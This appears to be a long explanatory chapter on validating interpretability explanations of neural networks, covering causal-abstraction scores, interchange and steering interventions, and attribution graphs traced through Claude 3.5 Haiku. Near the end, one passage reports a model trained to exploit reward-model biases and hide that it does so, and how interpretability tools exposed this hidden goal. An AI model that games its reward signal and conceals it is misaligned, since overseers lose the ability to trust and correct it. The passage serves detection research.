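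Some of the interventions also overwrite the unmapped components with noise. If these components are irrelevant, the noise should not change the output. Suppose the adding network outputs S + z + u, where u is the difference between two identical copies of x. On ordinary inputs u is always zero, so swapping S or z does not reveal its effect. But setting u to 2 raises the output by 2, for a squared error of 4. If a quarter of the interventions do this and the rest produce no error, the CAE is 1. Leaving u out of the summary makes no difference when predicting ordinary sums, but it would when predicting the effects of damage.

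Metrics that compare only outputs, statistical distributions or internal similarity did not reliably detect invalid explanations. Méloux and colleagues then ran six harder tests in which the invalid explanation either matched the valid one on all ordinary data or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the invalid explanation in only two of the six, partly because it checks only the final output and can miss errors in intermediate variables. The CAE without noise in the unmapped components detected four, and the full version detected all six.

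For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to recognise an invalid explanation, but rare errors take more to find. In one series of tests, transformers had to rank the tokens in a sequence, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest. This happens in one sequence out of ℓ, where ℓ is the sequence length, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, if an error appears in a share p of cases, a researcher needs about 3/p random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. For an error that affects one case in a thousand, that is about 3,000 tests.

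Adding noise can also make the two explanations harder to tell apart. In one of the six tests, it sometimes pushed the system into states that raised the error of the valid explanation. The benchmark is also limited because Méloux and colleagues designed both the metric and the tests it passed, and all their simplified models are deterministic. The CAE can check a proposed explanation but can't generate one.

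### Finding where an explanation holds

An interchange accuracy of 78% could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is right for some and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-step method for telling these cases apart.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes don't look like failures of the explanation.
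2. Find the site that best matches the proposed variable.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the site between them gives the predicted output in both directions, then look for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to this set.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate the expression "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens in the prompt. They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that an intermediate site stores the final answer, and its accuracy was about 78%. When they sorted the inputs, the hypothesis worked in a set where "A and B" was almost always false. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a site that stores only C would look as if it stored the answer.

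This explanation also accounts for the score. Suppose that the site stores C, and that A, B and C are independent and each true half the time. A swap then gives the wrong result only if C is false in the source and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. The chance of this is 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, so the accuracy would be about 81%.

Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure with "A and B" as the variable and also found the separate parts of that expression. The results indicate that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two expressions give the same answer for every input.

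The method also works on a less artificial task. The language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The explanation held mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. When a classifier that used only the position selected new inputs, the interchange accuracy on them was 90%. With a classifier based on the model's internal features, it was 98%.

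These high scores apply to a subset chosen because the explanation works there, so quoting them alone would be misleading. The fourth step guards against the worst form of this error, a subset that scored well by chance, because its high score would not hold on new inputs. A researcher should also report what share of all inputs the subset covers.

### How certain is the score?

Interchange scores are averages over a sample of inputs and interventions, and researchers often report them without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to add one. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

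√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 95% confidence, 1,000 tests give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,000.

The formula doesn't apply if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because every check is another chance of a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are valid at every number of tests simultaneously. The simplest kind widens the margin at 1,000 tests to 9.5 points. A better kind accounts for how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. For instance, patching 13 heads of GPT-2's name circuit restored about 97% of the correct behaviour on altered prompts. Establishing that the true figure was at least 90% took 102 tests with the better kind and 1,875 with the simplest.

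Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the average unbiased, they weight each result by how often they originally planned to choose that test, divided by how often they actually chose it. A test that they run five times as often as planned gets a weight of one fifth.

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Patching three of the heads restored 96% of the behaviour, so the score barely distinguishes a small part of the circuit from a much larger one. Asiaee also simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value for another image, the simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed 69% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of interventions,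 and a margin of error can't show which set is relevant.

### Can a swap create its own pathway?

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers swap activity along directions in activity space instead of swapping whole units. *Distributed alignment search* learns a rotation of that space, swaps the activity along a few of the new axes, and rotates back. It searches for the axes on which the effects of the swaps best match the hypothesis's predictions.

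In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that the result can be an illusion, because a swap can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, who include developers of the method, restate the argument with a tiny network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

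Normally, only h₃ carries x to the output, because h₂ stays constant and the output doesn't depend on h₁. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the activity along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would for the source input. The swap works only because it transfers variation in h₁ to h₂, even though its success makes the direction appear to store x.

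To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the next layer ignores and a part that affects it. If swapping along the second part alone has a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues reply that this test also rejects h₃, the unit that carries the number. Swapping h₃ gives 5, but swapping along only the part of it that affects the output gives 1.8. They conclude that the supposed illusions are a normal result of how networks represent information, since activity usually varies partly in directions that the next layer ignores.

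That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than the original, which weakens the swap. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the suspicious direction, so the test would reject neither. The example therefore shows that the test is unreliable in this network, but not that the worry behind it is mistaken.

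Wu and colleagues are more convincing about the evidence from real models. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2 that stores which of the two names comes first. In the MLP layers, their swaps produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Instead of this success rate, they relied on how far the logits shifted. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and report about 85% success on a different task in another language model, even on unfamiliar inputs.

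The underlying disagreement is about whether an explanation should include pathways that a network could use but normally doesn't. A researcher who wants to control the network might include these dormant pathways, while one who wants to know how it usually works would not. Ablation helps to distinguish them from the pathways the network normally uses. In the copying network, removing h₁ and h₂ changes no ordinary output, whereas removing h₃ reduces every output to zero. In a larger network, the researcher can ablate the whole layer that contains the direction. If this barely changes ordinary behaviour, a strong effect from manipulating the direction may come from a dormant pathway, although a backup component could also have compensated for the missing layer.

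### Maps that do the computing

A more general objection is that the map between the network and the hypothesis can be too complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output. The activations then contain everything about the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can calculate whatever the algorithm requires. After the swap, it translates the result back into activations that produce the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

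This also happens in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the names task in language models with random, untrained weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. In another experiment, simple maps fitted a network's first layer better than its later layers, which might suggest where a computation takes place, but the difference disappeared with more flexible maps.

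One reply is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks represent information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. The restriction may therefore cause a researcher to miss information represented nonlinearly, but lifting it makes it possible to find a match for anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise.

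Linear maps can also leave open which sum the adding network computes first. Suppose an early layer contains x, y and z in three separate units. Swapping along the direction that weights x and y equally changes (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), for an output of 12, as if the layer stored x + y. Swapping along the direction for y and z gives 13, as if it stored y + z. Both hypotheses pass every such test, because the layer contains all three numbers and the network hasn't added any of them yet. To find out which is right, the researcher has to test a later site that no longer contains the separate numbers.

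Méloux and colleagues respond by assigning each component to at most one variable, disturbing the unmapped components, and changing several variables at once. They say this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a researcher could still construct a complicated map that passes the test.

Sutter and colleagues' results with random networks suggest another safeguard, fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy serves as surrogate data, and only the trained network's advantage over it counts as evidence for the algorithm. The map's complexity may also be informative, since the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler during training.

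Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without saying what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm and compared the networks' internal activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, different algorithms based on sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to algorithms based on counting. The comparison uses linear maps, so it also assumes that the relevant information is linear.

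### Interventions in brains

An interchange intervention in a brain would require recording the activity of chosen neurons on one trial and recreating it on another. Neuroscientists can rarely do this, and their usual tools are coarser. A *lesion* destroys or disconnects tissue, and a drug can silence a region temporarily. In *optogenetics*, experimenters give neurons a light-sensitive protein and use light to switch those neurons on or off. They can target one type of cell and act within milliseconds, but they usually drive many cells together in a pattern that would not occur naturally.

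Jonas and Kording explain why lesions are even harder to interpret in brains than in the chip. Researchers usually cannot remove exactly one component, other regions may take over the lost function, and almost every behaviour depends on many functions at once. They can therefore infer little about what a damaged area computes from the loss of an ability.

Coarse interventions are more useful when a summary predicts a particular pattern of effects. For example, when Stine and colleagues silenced part of the superior colliculus, they could distinguish a role in ending decisions from a role in merely carrying out eye movements, because only the first predicts a longer delay when the monkey has to decide than when it is told where to look.

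This resembles an interchange intervention in that two accounts predicted different results. But the researchers had no map of values, so they could not calculate in advance how much a given dose should raise the decision threshold. Small circuits allow more precise tests. In the sea slug, Sakurai and colleagues could artificially strengthen or weaken one identified connection, which comes closer to setting a model variable to a chosen value.

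## A full example: from one prompt to a labelled diagram

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computation on this prompt and reduced it to a diagram with a few labelled boxes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and measures what several of its steps lose, mostly on a smaller research model with 18 layers.

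### Replacing neurons with features

Most neurons in a language model's MLP layers respond to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a stand-in for these layers, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

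If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activities of the features at that layer are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the predicted output of the layer's MLP is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

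These features miss part of what the MLPs do. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Replacing the MLPs in every layer with the features produces a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Errors also build up across layers, because each layer receives input that earlier errors have already altered.

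The cross-layer design also hides some of the order in which things happen. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven links between Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer, and the average path from the prompt to the answer shrank from 3.7 links to 2.3. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph leaves out. If the original network works that way too, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right answer by a different mechanism.

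### Making the stand-in exact for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original on half of the test prompts does not reliably explain why the original gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed. They also add an *error term* at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the features' prediction. With these changes, all activations and logits match the original's exactly.

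This match is automatic, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. Suppose an MLP computes x² and the features approximate it as 2x. At x = 3, the MLP gives 9 and the features give 6, so the error term is 3. The corrected stand-in, 2x + 3, is exact at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 11 instead of 16. A transcoder with no features would also be exact at x = 3, with an error term of 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it further away.

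For the same reason, the model built for the Dallas prompt doesn't apply to a prompt about Oakland. The new city changes the features' errors and may change the attention patterns, but the local model keeps the old values of both. Lindsey and colleagues had to build a second model for Oakland.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations in both versions of the 18-layer model to see how fast the two diverge. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, and the size of the effects could become badly wrong even when their direction was roughly right. The researchers also held attention fixed in the original, so the test leaves out differences caused by changes in attention.

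### Drawing the graph

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the only nonlinear operation left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature is therefore a simple sum, and every term in the sum becomes an edge in an *attribution graph*:

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activity of the source feature, and w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from its output to the target, either directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.4 and error terms contribute 0.6, the total input is 4, and the Texas feature has an activity of 4 if its threshold is below 4.

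The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature active at two token positions appears as two nodes, so the graph doesn't merge positions, but it leaves out every inactive feature.

Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so an analyst who traces an effect back to one has reached a dead end. To measure how often this happens, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Writing N for the resulting matrix, they add up the influence along paths of every length:

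B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Edges lead only to later layers, so there are no loops and the series ends. The sum is therefore always finite, unlike the similar sum that Bates and colleagues computed for the fly connectome.

The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The *completeness score* is more lenient, measuring how much of each node's input comes from features or tokens and giving more weight to influential nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started in error terms, which nobody can interpret.

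Using absolute values can overstate a node's importance. If a feature raises the logit for "Austin" by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another, the feature looks influential, even though removing it from the linear model would leave the logit unchanged.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They prune the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and lowers completeness by about 20%.

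They call the thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group", they show what different node thresholds would do:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores count every removed node as an error. Keeping 236 nodes instead of 55 raises completeness by 0.17 but leaves 181 more nodes to interpret.

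For the graphs in the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes of interest so that pruning would not remove them. This makes a graph easier to explore, but the researchers' expectations then partly determine what stays in it.

### Merging features by hand

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes do similar things. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merge the three features into one *supernode*. Similarly, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's laws and government. The legal part of its meaning is irrelevant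 to the Dallas prompt but might matter a great deal in another.

The analyst has a lot of freedom at this step. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their connections, depending on what they want to claim about the mechanism. They tried clustering features automatically by their output vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. This is less strict than requiring equal total weights, which would make the grouping lossless.

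To draw an arrow from supernode S to supernode T, they compute a weighted average over the members of T:

strength = Σ_{t in T} e_t (Σ_{s in S} N_ts) / Σ_{t in T} e_t

N_ts is the share of t's input that comes from s, and e_t is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two members. The first gets 90% of its input from outside T, including 60% from S, and the second gets 10% from outside, including 5% from S. The strength is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.55, whereas a plain average would give 0.33. The weighting makes sense if the second member mostly repeats the activity of the first, but the diagram shows only one arrow, so a reader can't tell that the two members differ.

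Supernodes also need labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote most of theirs by hand, after finding automated ones less reliable, and they still made mistakes. One of the features that Haiku uses for 36 + 59 detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They mistook it for a feature that represents sums ending in 5, based on its examples in ordinary text. They could correct such errors by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A Texas feature can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every context in which it might be active.

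According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours. Testing that picture can take longer.

### The ledger

The table lists what each step discards and the figure that the researchers give for the loss.

| Step | What it discards | Published figure | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
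| Replace MLPs with features | Part of the MLPs' output; the order of some repeated steps | 21.7% reconstruction error | Haiku |
| Run the replacement model alone | Nothing further, but errors build up | Same next token on 50% of prompts | 18-layer model |
| Fix attention and add error terms | Why the heads attend where they do; the content of the error terms | 39% of influence starts in error terms | 18-layer model, one prompt |
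| Compute linear effects | Inactive features | None | – |
| Prune | Less influential nodes and edges | Completeness falls by about 20% | 18-layer model |
| Merge into supernodes | Differences between the members | None | – |
| Name the supernodes | Exceptions and finer distinctions | None | – |

These figures can't be combined into a score for the Dallas diagram, because they come from different models and prompts and measure different things. No figure measures the steps that turn dozens or hundreds of nodes into a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups are coherent. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

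### Testing the Dallas diagram

In the finished diagram, the "Dallas" supernode promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". A second route runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also links Dallas features directly to the answer, so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

So far the diagram describes only the replacement model. After settling on the groups and labels, Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on Haiku itself using *steering*, which raises or lowers the activity of chosen features while the original model runs. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to complete the sentence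 with something other than a capital.

They also activated the California features from the Oakland prompt's graph during the Dallas prompt, while inhibiting the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". As in an interchange intervention, the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer, so this is the best evidence that a "Texas" step contributes to the original answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the answer normally depends on that step and how much on the shortcut.

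The interventions were strong, which is one reason for caution. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their original activity, because setting them to zero was not enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They chose the strengths by trial, and typically tested several ranges of layers before using the one with the largest effect. Such strong steering might also produce effects that don't occur at normal levels of activity.

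The method also guarantees some of the agreement. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and adding its effect separately at each one could count it twice. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, up to a chosen layer, and hold them fixed. Any feature that takes its input within this range has to respond to the direct effects as the graph predicts, so if the Texas features lie in it, their response to inhibiting "Dallas" is a weak test. Effects beyond this range are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

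In a broader test on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is fairly good, though guaranteed effects may account for some of the correlation, and many of the individual influences could still be wrong.

Haiku's addition circuit has an example of such an error. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

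### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they show what the method can find but not how often it works.

The graphs often fail because they don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier and that this promotes saying "Sally". It leaves out the induction mechanism that finds what came after the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B and not to any knowledge that 1945 is right.

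Inactive features can matter too, but a graph of active features can't show them. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Finding a mechanism this way requires a good guess about which comparison to make.

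Error terms can make up most of the nodes when an input is unusual. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The analysts could see that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them.

The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specialised as the transcoder got larger. A general feature can also be inactive in cases that specialised features cover, so that it represents something like "American cities except New York and Los Angeles". Two supernodes with the same name in different graphs may therefore contain different features, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism recurs across prompts.

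One might hope to solve this by drawing a single graph for all prompts. A transcoder does provide fixed weights between features, but with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many strong weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the fixed weight V_st from feature s to feature t by how often the two are active together:

V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

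where E is an average over many tokens. This brings out many more connections that make sense, but it relies heavily on which features occur together and treats inhibition badly. If s always silences t, the two are never active at once, so E[a_s a_t] is zero and a strong inhibitory connection disappears. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task works better. In the addition problems, most of the fixed connections were interpretable.

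Despite these gaps, the graphs can reveal things that are not obvious from a model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. In a test of 100 short messages, one feature that represents these biases was active on all of them when they were formatted as a dialogue with an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. The model also tended to follow its poems with a rhyme about the poem itself. In one example, inhibiting the bias features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and they warn that finding nothing suspicious with this method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

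### Automating the groups

Grouping by hand is too slow for large numbers of graphs. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) tests whether a language model can form the supernodes from descriptions of the features. On prompts like the one about Dallas, the model produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. On automated measures of interpretability, its groups did as well as those made by people.

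The result shows that a language model can find a group that a human analyst would expect. But it could form this group from the feature descriptions and the fact, learned in training, that Dallas is in Texas, without learning anything about how the features interact. Claude could likewise list the heads in GPT-2's name circuit from memory. A score of 97 out of 100 also doesn't establish that the supernode drives the answer. Establishing that would require steering the supernode, and also trying the pipeline on prompts where the traced model is known to use only a shortcut. The pipeline's other application depends less on every group being right. It annotated 200 graphs from Wikipedia text, and a language model then picked out those that seemed worth a person's time.

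*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) instead groups features by how they behave on new prompts. A language model lists the concepts in the original prompt and writes short test sentences about each. The method records where in each sentence every feature is most active, then applies fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the sentences stands for that word. A feature in the seventh layer or later that tends to peak on words such as "is" probably promotes whatever comes next, so it gets a label like "say Austin".

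Birardi compared these groups with clusters based on geometric measures, such as the cosine similarity of the features' activations. Peak tokens were 2.3 times as consistent within the groups as within the geometric clusters (0.425 against 0.183). But the rules use the position of the peaks to form the groups, which gives them an advantage on this measure. The geometric clusters were more compact, but their algorithm is designed to make them so. Even the better consistency score is below 0.5, so the groups are far from uniform.

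Birardi also gives scores for a version of the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Reducing the graph to the features in the chosen supernodes lowered the replacement score from 0.72 to 0.57 and the completeness score from 0.90 to 0.83. The scores are useful for choosing which features to keep, but they can't validate the grouping, because sorting the chosen features into supernodes at random would give the same scores.

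Steering is a better test, and researchers outside Anthropic can now try it on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released software that draws attribution graphs and runs interventions on models with up to 14 billion weights, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. (Three of its four authors give Anthropic as their affiliation, and it has the same blind spots for attention and error terms.)

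In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo have since added the causal test that the first version of probe prompting lacked. They ran 45,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B in which they swapped one entity for another, much as Lindsey and colleagues had swapped Texas for California. The labelled supernodes steered the model as predicted in all four domains of factual knowledge tested. This supports the labels much more strongly than the consistency scores do, and it comes from researchers who did not develop attribution graphs. However, they tested only factual prompts on one small model, and a different grouping of the same features might steer the model equally well.
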